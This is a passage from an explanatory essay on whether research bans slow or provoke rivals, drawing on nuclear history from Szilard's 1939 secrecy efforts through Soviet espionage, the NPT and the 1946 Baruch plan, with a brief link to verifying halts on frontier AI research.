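# Research bans on dangerous technologies: what the history of nuclear proliferation shows

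## What is a research ban, and how could it slow rivals or provoke them?

A research ban forbids people to investigate or test something. A ban on building, owning or using what the research makes possible is a different rule. Most states, for example, have outlawed the bomb but left nuclear physics free. People propose research bans when a line of work looks dangerous before anyone has finished it. Supporters hope to gain time or to keep the dangerous technology from ever existing. Opponents argue that a ban gives the lead to whoever ignores it, or drives rivals to do the same work in secret.

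Both camps cite nuclear weapons. Proliferation, the spread of a weapon or the ability to make it to states that lacked it, has been slower than many experts expected. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020), many knowledgeable commentators in the mid-1960s assumed that the number of nuclear states would rise as design information became easier to get and uranium more plentiful. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists nine such states today: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. The same dispute has returned over artificial intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could confirm a halt to research leading towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

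Whether the nuclear record supports bans depends a good deal on what governments banned and at what stage of weapons development.

### From an idea to an arsenal

Developing a nuclear weapon begins with theory. In 1939 physicists learned that splitting atoms could set off a chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in the Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear* that researchers in Germany, Japan, Britain, America and the Soviet Union tried to warn their governments of the possible consequences. All five countries then began small exploratory programmes. Theoretical work needs trained people and paper, and outsiders have almost no way to detect it. A rule can stop researchers from publishing at this stage, but it can hardly stop them from thinking about the problem.

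Next, physicists have to measure by experiment how readily neutrons split uranium nuclei and how many new neutrons each split releases, and then show that a reaction can sustain itself. This takes laboratories and, later, a reactor, which a government can license or close. But engineers use the same measurements to design power stations, so a rule strict enough to stop the weapons research would also stop much other work.

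Then the project needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, because no nuclear bomb works without one of them. Producing either takes industrial plants. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant has to raise that share greatly. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a reactor has to make it from uranium, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

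The Soviet programme shows how much this step matters. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb effort, had given Moscow a reasonably complete picture of what the Americans had tried and what had worked, though Soviet administrators did not fully trust the stolen data and made their own scientists reproduce it. Yet according to the Encyclopedia of Military Science, the supply of raw materials was the main constraint on the first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949. American officials had recognised this constraint too, and during the war they tried to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of uranium ore.

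Making bomb material has since become easier. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates uranium isotopes, uses less energy than older enrichment methods and fits into smaller buildings that are harder to find. The same centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material.

Weapon design means working out how to make the material explode, using calculations and trials with conventional explosives. A small team can do it in a few buildings. Unlike enrichment, much of this work has no civilian use, so it is easier to condemn once discovered, but that doesn't make it easier to find. A nuclear test, by contrast, shakes the ground and may throw debris into the air, so other states usually learn of it.

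A state can build a nuclear weapon without testing it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) counts a state as a possessor if it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, and treats a test as neither necessary nor sufficient. India exploded a device in 1974 but insisted that it was not a weapon. The last step is to build an arsenal, which means making many bombs and fitting them to aircraft or missiles.

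A ban is therefore easiest to enforce in the middle of this sequence and at the test. The early steps are the easiest to give up, because nobody has yet built factories or careers around them, but they are also the hardest to check. By the time a programme is large enough for outsiders to see, the research that the ban was supposed to prevent is largely done.

### Who makes the rule, and for whom

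The mildest form of restraint is a voluntary agreement among scientists not to publish. It requires no law or inspectors, but it works only if everyone who knows the result goes along. The scientists can continue their research, but they withhold the findings from people who might use them.

National law binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about bomb design and the production of fissile material secret from the moment it was created, a rule that lawyers call "born secret". The law restricts sharing this information more than discovering it. A government could go further and make the research itself a crime, but the ban would not apply abroad, so any effect on rivals would be indirect.

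Victors in war can impose a ban on a defeated state, as the Allies did to Germany after 1945 and the United Nations Security Council did to Iraq after 1991. These cases come closest to a true research ban backed by force. They show something about what coercion can achieve, but little about what two undefeated rivals would accept from each other.

Rivals of that kind need a treaty, which binds only the states that join and usually lets them leave. A few treaties explicitly forbid research on nuclear weapons. The Treaty of Pelindaba, in force since 2009, makes Africa a zone free of nuclear weapons, and the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba* page lists research first among the prohibited activities. Article 3, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty (Pelindaba Treaty)* (1996), commits each party "not to conduct research on" any nuclear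 explosive device and not to seek or give help with such research. Article 8 protects peaceful nuclear science.

The Treaty of Pelindaba bans research on nuclear explosives, but its routine inspections check only that nobody diverts nuclear material to make them. They could miss a team designing a bomb on computers, since that work diverts no material. The treaty also allows special inspections, but only after one party suspects another and complains. The complaining party must wait thirty days for an explanation before taking the matter to an African commission. The commission allows a further forty-five days and can then ask for an inspection with access to any relevant information and place. The treaty is good evidence that states will sign a research ban, but weak evidence that anyone can enforce one, because it covers a continent where only South Africa had built a bomb, and South Africa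 had already dismantled its arsenal.

Test bans are also research bans, because designers test a device to find out whether it works. The 1963 treaty outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Our World in Data counts 178 tests in 1962, the peak year. There have been almost none in the past two decades, and only North Korea has tested recently. This is the widest restraint on weapons research that nuclear diplomacy has produced, and it applies to the most visible step in that research.

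Scher distinguishes banned research, which nobody may do, from controlled research, which people may do under monitoring. Most nuclear work in most countries is controlled in this sense.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids and permits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the centre of the system. It did not ban nuclear weapons research, though people often describe it as if it had. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that meet this definition are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Article I forbids these five states to hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. Article VI obliges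 all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

Everyone else promises in Article II not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek help in making them. Article II does not mention research, but under Article IV nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they respect Articles I and II. In Article IV the parties also promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information.

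Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These cover all fissile material, and the raw uranium or thorium used to make it, in all the states' peaceful activities. Inspectors measure what enters and leaves a plant to check whether any material is missing.

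William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enriching uranium would not in itself violate Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nor would stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, provided safeguards covered both. Research on the properties of plutonium metal was "clearly permitted", he said in the testimony, which the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes. The question of where manufacture begins remained open. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2009) reprinted Foster's remarks in an appendix four decades later, when lawyers were arguing over whether Iran had broken the treaty.

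A state can therefore come close to a bomb without violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists call this position nuclear latency, meaning that a state has the skills and plants to build a weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes a document in which a State Department analyst warned, as the treaty neared approval, that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under it, then withdraw and build a bomb. Article X allows withdrawal on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The analyst recommended that the United States keep up its presence abroad so that vulnerable countries did not feel pushed towards a bomb.

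Some experts have thought it was a mistake to leave research free. Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, warned in the 1970s that energy programmes offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". States still dispute how far the right in Article IV extends, and *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* calls the clause perhaps the treaty's most controversial provision as currently applied. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that although an energy programme gives a state technology it could misuse, it also raises the odds that others will detect a move towards a bomb and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. If so, allowing peaceful research helps enforce the ban on weapons, because it keeps the scientists and plants where inspectors can see them.

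### Slower, faster or no different

A ban could slow a rival by denying it knowledge that it must then spend time rediscovering. The delay is shorter if another step would have held the rival up anyway, as a shortage of uranium held up the Soviet Union. A ban can also make the work more expensive if suppliers refuse to sell or scientists choose fields where they don't risk prison. Finally, it can reassure rivals, because a government that wants a weapon mainly out of fear of its neighbour's programme has less reason to continue if it can see that the neighbour has stopped.

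A ban could also provoke rivals. When a government suddenly forbids research on a technology, its rivals may conclude that the technology works. States that obey a ban leave less competition for a state that defies it, and the chance of a lead may tempt a state that would never have joined a crowded race. Continuing the work in secret damages trust even more, because outsiders who cannot see how far it has gone will tend to assume the worst and speed up their own work.

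Much of this stems from what political scientists call the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defined it as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened any state with a coast or colonies. The dilemma can arise even when neither side wants a war. In the same way, an enrichment plant that a state keeps as insurance after swearing off the bomb looks to its neighbour like a head start on a weapon.

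A ban may also have little effect. In that case, states with no interest in a weapon sign and comply, giving up nothing they want, while states that badly want one stay out, cheat or withdraw. The treaty then appears to have restrained its members, though each would have behaved the same without it. This selection effect is a particular problem for statistical tests of the NPT.

These hypotheses make different predictions, at least in principle. If bans slow rivals, a state that wanted the weapon should take longer to build it, or be more likely to give up, than a similar state outside the ban. If bans provoke rivals, they should start or speed up programmes once they learn of the restriction, and documents or testimony should show their leaders reacting to it. If bans do nothing, states that stop should decide to do so before they decide to sign. The same ban may slow a poor state, provoke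 a frightened one and have no effect on a third, so there is probably no single answer that covers every case.

### Two states and one decision

A small example shows why inspection matters so much. Two states each decide whether to race for a weapon or refrain, without knowing what the other will do. If both refrain, each gets a benefit of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they have spent heavily and are no safer. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

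| A state's choice | Its result if the rival refrains | Its result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, without inspection | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with inspection | 2 | 1 |

Without inspection, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival refrains, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and end with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both refrained. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and goodwill does not solve it, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing.

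Suppose that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a side that races alone, and that being caught lowers its payoff by 4, for example through sanctions or the loss of an ally. Suppose also that neither side is punished if both race. The average penalty for racing alone is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the payoff falls to 4 − 2 = 2. Each side now does better to refrain if its rival refrains, but still does better to race if its rival races.

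A state's best choice thus depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival refraining. On average, refraining is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Refraining is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than one half.

With inspection, a state that trusts its rival to refrain now has good reason to refrain too, but inspection has not created that trust. The game now resembles what Jervis, borrowing from Rousseau, calls the Stag Hunt, in which hunters who stay at their posts will all eat well, but each may run after a rabbit if he doubts the others. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes. Two governments that each see a 40 per cent chance of the other refraining will race, while two slightly more hopeful governments would have refrained under the same inspections.

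Better inspection lowers the threshold. Refraining is the better choice when *p* exceeds 1 divided by the average penalty. If inspectors catch nine lone racers in ten, the average penalty is 3.6 and a state needs only about 28 per cent confidence in its rival. If they catch one in four, the penalty falls to 1, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. Inspectors may be able to catch nine in ten when racing requires an enrichment plant, but even one in four looks optimistic when it requires only calculations on paper. This is a large part of why nuclear agreements attach their checks to material.

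A state's decision also depends on how badly it would fare if it refrained alone. Jervis held that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If the payoff for refraining alone is −4 instead of 0, with the original inspections, a state needs to be more than 83 per cent confident that its rival will refrain before it does so itself. If the payoff rises to 0.5, perhaps through a security guarantee (a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one), about 33 per cent is enough. Jervis recounts that in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe.

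States also differ in how much they want the weapon. A state that values a lone lead at 6 still expects 4 from racing after the average penalty, and it will race whatever its rival does. A state that values a lone lead at only 2 would hold back if its rival did, even without inspectors. The treaty changes the behaviour of states between these two, and how many there are has to be judged from the historical record.

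The example leaves out time, which can help or hurt. Jervis points out that states can split a large bargain into small steps, so that each can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. This works when a single betrayal does little harm, but not against a breakout, a dash to the forbidden capability completed before others can respond, because the cheat needs to succeed only once. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later. Inspection can give warning, but the warning must come early enough for someone to act.

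### How many states tried

The most useful count of countries that wanted nuclear weapons comes from Bleek (2017), *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, a set of country histories compiled so that scholars could test theories against agreed dates. Thirty-one countries are known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. Sources disagree about how many launched programmes. The summary at Harvard's Belfer Center, which published the paper, gives seventeen, while another copy of Bleek's summary, at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives sixteen. Sixteen seems more likely, because Gudbergsdottir, in a news story from Bleek's own institute, also gives that figure and credits it to the paper's introduction.

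In Our World in Data's version of the data, a state "considers" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to seek them, or if it builds up relevant abilities without a dedicated programme. It "pursues" them once it has an active programme to get a bomb or to be able to build one at short notice. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil but do not count as possessors, because they never had operational control of them. South Africa does count. It is the only possessor to have dismantled its whole arsenal, so ten states have acquired the bomb but only nine have it now.

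Roughly two thirds of the thirty-one countries that explored building a nuclear bomb never got one. About half never went beyond exploring, but about six in ten of those that launched a programme succeeded. Restraint, whatever produced it, was more common before a state had committed money and prestige than afterwards. This is consistent with bans working best early, but equally consistent with the states that continued being those that wanted the bomb most, which no rule would have stopped.

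The totals also don't show why the other countries stopped. Our World in Data counts more than a dozen countries that were still considering or pursuing nuclear weapons at the end of the 1970s, years after the NPT took effect, and almost all of them later gave up. A treaty, a threat, an ally's promise, a change of government or the expense could each explain some of those decisions. The count includes only exploration that became known, so it may miss countries that dropped the idea early, perhaps because a ban made it look hopeless.

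## Did scientists' secrecy slow the first atomic bombs?

Before any government had a programme to build the bomb, some physicists tried to keep their results from Germany through a voluntary agreement not to publish, the mildest kind of restraint.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Berlin when Hitler took power, was the first to try secrecy. In 1933 he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, and each of those struck another atom, the reaction would multiply and release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would behave this way. He patented the idea in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. A year later he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

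According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history drawn from the physicists' own papers, leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian Wellerstein sympathised with the sceptics because Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear process that nobody had observed.

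### The French refusal

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium. He realized at once that the fragments might release the neutrons he needed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had also thought of this but put the odds at about one in ten. When Szilard sent word that this should be kept secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", as Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968).

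On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the strongest French group, to say that physicists might have to stop publishing and that a cable would follow if they agreed to do so. Weeks passed without a cable. Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission work but not secrecy, so the French learned only that they had a competitor. In March they published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

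Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing. On 15 March German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, persuaded Fermi to delay the Columbia papers. When the news from Paris reached them, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He argued that if the Americans kept withholding their results, Joliot would have to withhold his too, since otherwise they would see his work without sharing their own.

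At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, which left only the French to agree.

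They replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's discovery of neutrons. In fact that group had found only stray neutrons that appear some seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard cabled a correction, but Joliot answered that he would publish.

The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), attributes the French refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the pact. Weart gives a fuller explanation. Joliot believed in open science and, like a government asked to disarm, feared being the only one to refrain. The French doubted that everyone would keep a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed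 to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also assumed that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. The mistaken news report was probably more an excuse than a reason, since correcting it changed nothing.

The French paper of 22 April estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). It prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries. A pact could hardly have prevented this for long. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another. Soviet physicists also measured the released neutrons. At best, a pact would have delayed research by some months, though even a short delay was valuable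 in 1939.

### How the Americans fell silent

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his own paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would work, though he also threatened to publish it unless the government took some action. He persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay an article predicting that reactors would produce the element later named plutonium.

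Then in June two Berkeley physicists, who hadn't seen the connection with bombs, published the first step towards making that element. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers released the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately. Within weeks American journals had almost stopped publishing on fission, without any government order. The physicists continued their experiments, whereas geneticists agreed to pause some of theirs in 1974.

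Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because German armies were overrunning France, but also because his plan was easier to maintain. It needed the consent of editors in one country, while Szilard's had needed the consent of every important laboratory in four countries. Breit's plan also promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date.

### Did the graphite secret matter?

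The argument that this censorship slowed Germany depends largely on one measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of their department, persuaded him to agree.

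In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption. Germany dropped graphite and came to depend on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted, as *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts. Weart suggested that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That now looks doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) translates the German wartime reports and simulates Bothe's experiment with modern data. Bothe did overestimate neutron absorption, mainly because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, but Fermi's team used the same wrong value. The larger difference was in the graphite itself. Pure carbon has an absorption of 3.2 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's first working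 reactor and 7.7 for Bothe's Siemens graphite. Traces of boron, which readily absorbs neutrons, account for most of the gap.

German physicists discovered this without American help. Wilhelm Hanle reported boron in the Siemens graphite in April 1941, three months after Bothe's measurement. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but rejected graphite anyway, judging that German industry could not make anything purer. Hotter furnaces could remove most other impurities but not boron, so the coke used to make the graphite had to be low in boron from the start. The Americans had found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, but Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steelmakers badly needed whatever coke was available.

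Publishing the withheld value could still have helped Germany a little. Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns was very close to the true value, although Park and colleagues attribute this to errors that happened to cancel. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, had predicted the same figure, so seeing it in print might have led the Germans to look for boron a year earlier, when the army was more patient. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the Americans ordered 250 tons for their first reactor. A published paper could also do harm only if readers noticed it, and according to Ord, Soviet physicists published a sound assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 that other countries did not take up. On balance, secrecy probably did little to slow the German reactor effort.

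The plutonium secret did not last long in Germany either. According to Ord's dates, the Germans worked out the idea for themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, from spies.

### What Moscow learned from silence and from spies

Anyone who knew the field could notice the secrecy. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving as a Red Army lieutenant in 1942 when he saw that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

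Flerov reacted just as critics of research bans would predict. It is much less clear whether Stalin did, because spies' reports had reached Moscow first. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on its findings that autumn. Moscow did not act on them, according to the historian David Holloway, because the German army was nearing the city and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). A scientist's appeal had not been enough either. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had called for a military nuclear programme while leading Moscow scientists opposed the idea.

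On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a bomb was possible. Holloway connects the order with later information about German work on a bomb, which reached Stalin by another route, and does not include Flerov in that explanation. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also ties the revival of research to intelligence about Germany, Britain and the United States. The archive that holds Kurchatov (1944) credits both Stalin's scientists and intelligence reports in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*. Flerov's letter was therefore probably one of several influences. Stalin could learn from it that the Americans were hiding something, but from a stolen report he could also learn how much uranium a bomb needed and how long it might take to build.

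Neither kind of warning produced a full effort. Beria told the scientists that if the intelligence proved false he would send them all "into the cellars", according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. In September 1944 Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, complained to Beria that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory". In May 1945 the two men asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin ordered a crash programme after the bombing of Hiroshima, which had shown that the weapon worked, the most valuable secret about it. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, a third of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

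Spies did speed up the Soviet work once it was under way. In 1943 they revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium, which Soviet physicists had believed impossible, and that it would make plutonium. In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, supplied a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Ord cites a common estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. It may have brought the first test forward by less than that, because the country was short of uranium. Kurchatov reckoned that a hundred tons of captured German uranium oxide saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor.

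Even careful deletions could reveal information. In August 1945 the American army released the Smyth Report to mark what its scientists could discuss in public. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, the build-up of fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut down a reactor. The army cut the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the cut that the problem was important.

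In a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, Katja Grace judged Szilard's secrecy efforts more kindly than this history might suggest. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for unrelated reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes this as limited or ambiguous success at best and calls Ord more sceptical. Ord's main evidence is that Soviet spies got past security even at Los Alamos, although he concedes that the Soviet Union had unusually many willing recruits in Western communist circles.

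The two verdicts hardly conflict, because Grace asked whether physicists' silence slowed Germany, while Ord asked whether a government's secrecy could keep information from the Soviet Union. They are not independent where they overlap, since both rely on the same episodes of 1939 and 1940, and Ord refers readers to Grace for the details of Szilard's campaign. Both also wrote before Park and colleagues re-examined the graphite, and that later work makes the benefit Grace allowed for look even smaller.

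### A race against a stalled programme

Political scientists call it reactive proliferation when a state pursues a weapon because a rival has it or seems to be building it. The American bomb began this way. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, and Heisenberg was still there. In summer 1939, Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would also get uranium from the Belgian Congo. Their worry led to the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Wellerstein told Grace that the letter produced only a modest committee and that the real impetus came from the MAUD report in 1941.

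American secrecy was partly why the United States needed that prompting from the British. Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate the explosive isotope of uranium, had orders not to discuss this work with Fermi and Szilard. Szilard believed this kept American physicists from telling the government that a uranium bomb was feasible until the British, whose research was less compartmentalised, had done so.

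The United States made its major commitment in September 1942 and spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as it had in the previous three. By then Germany had effectively dropped out. In a February 1942 review, the German army had concluded that uranium work would not decide the war, and it handed the work to the education ministry. Holloway cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in the German project, while the American one employed 125,000 at its peak. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes a later explanation by Rudolf Peierls, a former assistant of Heisenberg's who had calculated in Britain how little uranium a bomb needed. Peierls wrote that the Germans never made that estimate carefully and so thought a bomb was harder to build than it was.

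Fear also drove the German side. Heisenberg claimed after the war that the Nazi government took up nuclear physics because it heard that the American military was funding it. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that no American money for a bomb existed then. If Heisenberg remembered correctly, each country was partly reacting to a programme it had imagined.

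Britain and the United States did surprisingly little to check Germany's progress towards a bomb. American investigators on a mission called Alsos followed the troops in search of German laboratories only after the Normandy landings. In Strasbourg in November 1944, they found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, which showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Houghton, in a University of Maryland thesis, credits American intelligence with judging the German programme correctly.

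The discovery that the German project was small came too late to affect the decision to race, and it didn't stop the work. The Manhattan Project had spent about half its total budget in 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else did. By spring 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, even Szilard was asking what the bomb was for. German secrecy was only partly to blame for the Allies' mistake. It left them without evidence to weigh against their fears, but few people in wartime would have trusted a German announcement that the project was small.

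### Shutting out an ally

After the war, American secrecy hit Britain hardest, though it had helped the United States more than any other country had. British scientists had joined the Manhattan Project under an agreement that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed at Quebec in 1943. A year later the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Most members of Congress did not know about these agreements. While they debated the Atomic Energy Act in early 1946, news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. The Act, which President Truman signed that August, barred the transfer of secret nuclear information to any foreign country, including Britain.

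The Act's restrictions alone do not explain why Britain built the bomb it tested in October 1952, because British plans for a bomb were older than the Act. Churchill decided in 1941 that Britain should build one, before the project moved across the Atlantic. Clement Attlee's government approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the Act. A small group of ministers formally decided to make the weapon in January 1947, when the Act was in force, but their reasons went well beyond it. They did not want to rely on an America that might withdraw from Europe again, and they thought a great power ought to have the bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had told colleagues that he did not want any successor of his to be talked to the way his American counterpart had just talked to him.

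The Act changed Britain's programme by forcing its scientists to reconstruct from memory and new experiments what they had helped work out at Los Alamos, and to build their own plants to make the material for bombs. This must have slowed them, though perhaps not by much, since they still remembered much of the work. The Act also removed the most plausible alternative to an independent arsenal. In 1949 the two governments discussed having America make most of the weapons and Britain hold some of them. The talks were already in difficulty when the British arrested Fuchs in early 1950, and his confession ended them. Congress reopened the exchange of weapons information in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

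## Could the United States and the Soviet Union have agreed to stop?

In the summer of 1946, while Congress was writing a law to keep nuclear secrets at home, American diplomats offered, unsuccessfully, to put the whole technology under United Nations control. The United States and the Soviet Union had another opportunity to agree in 1949, when neither had yet built a hydrogen bomb, but nobody asked the Soviet government. People often cite both episodes to show that rivals cannot agree to stop, though the two governments negotiated only in the first.

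### What the United Nations would have owned

The offer began with a committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. They asked a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer to devise a scheme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 the most detailed American proposal for international control.

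The consultants did not think inspection was enough. They wanted a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own everything dangerous. It would mine and refine the uranium, make all the fissile material and run its own reactors and laboratories. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, so nobody would have to work out what it was for. Countries could still do peaceful research and generate nuclear power under licence. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed could not be turned into a bomb.

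Under the scheme, the Authority's own scientists would have continued research on nuclear explosives so that no single country could get ahead. The consultants also proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, none would have a decisive lead.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. He left mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence. The original report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and an end to the great powers' Security Council veto on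 atomic matters. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" when he presented the plan on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005).

### Who would go first

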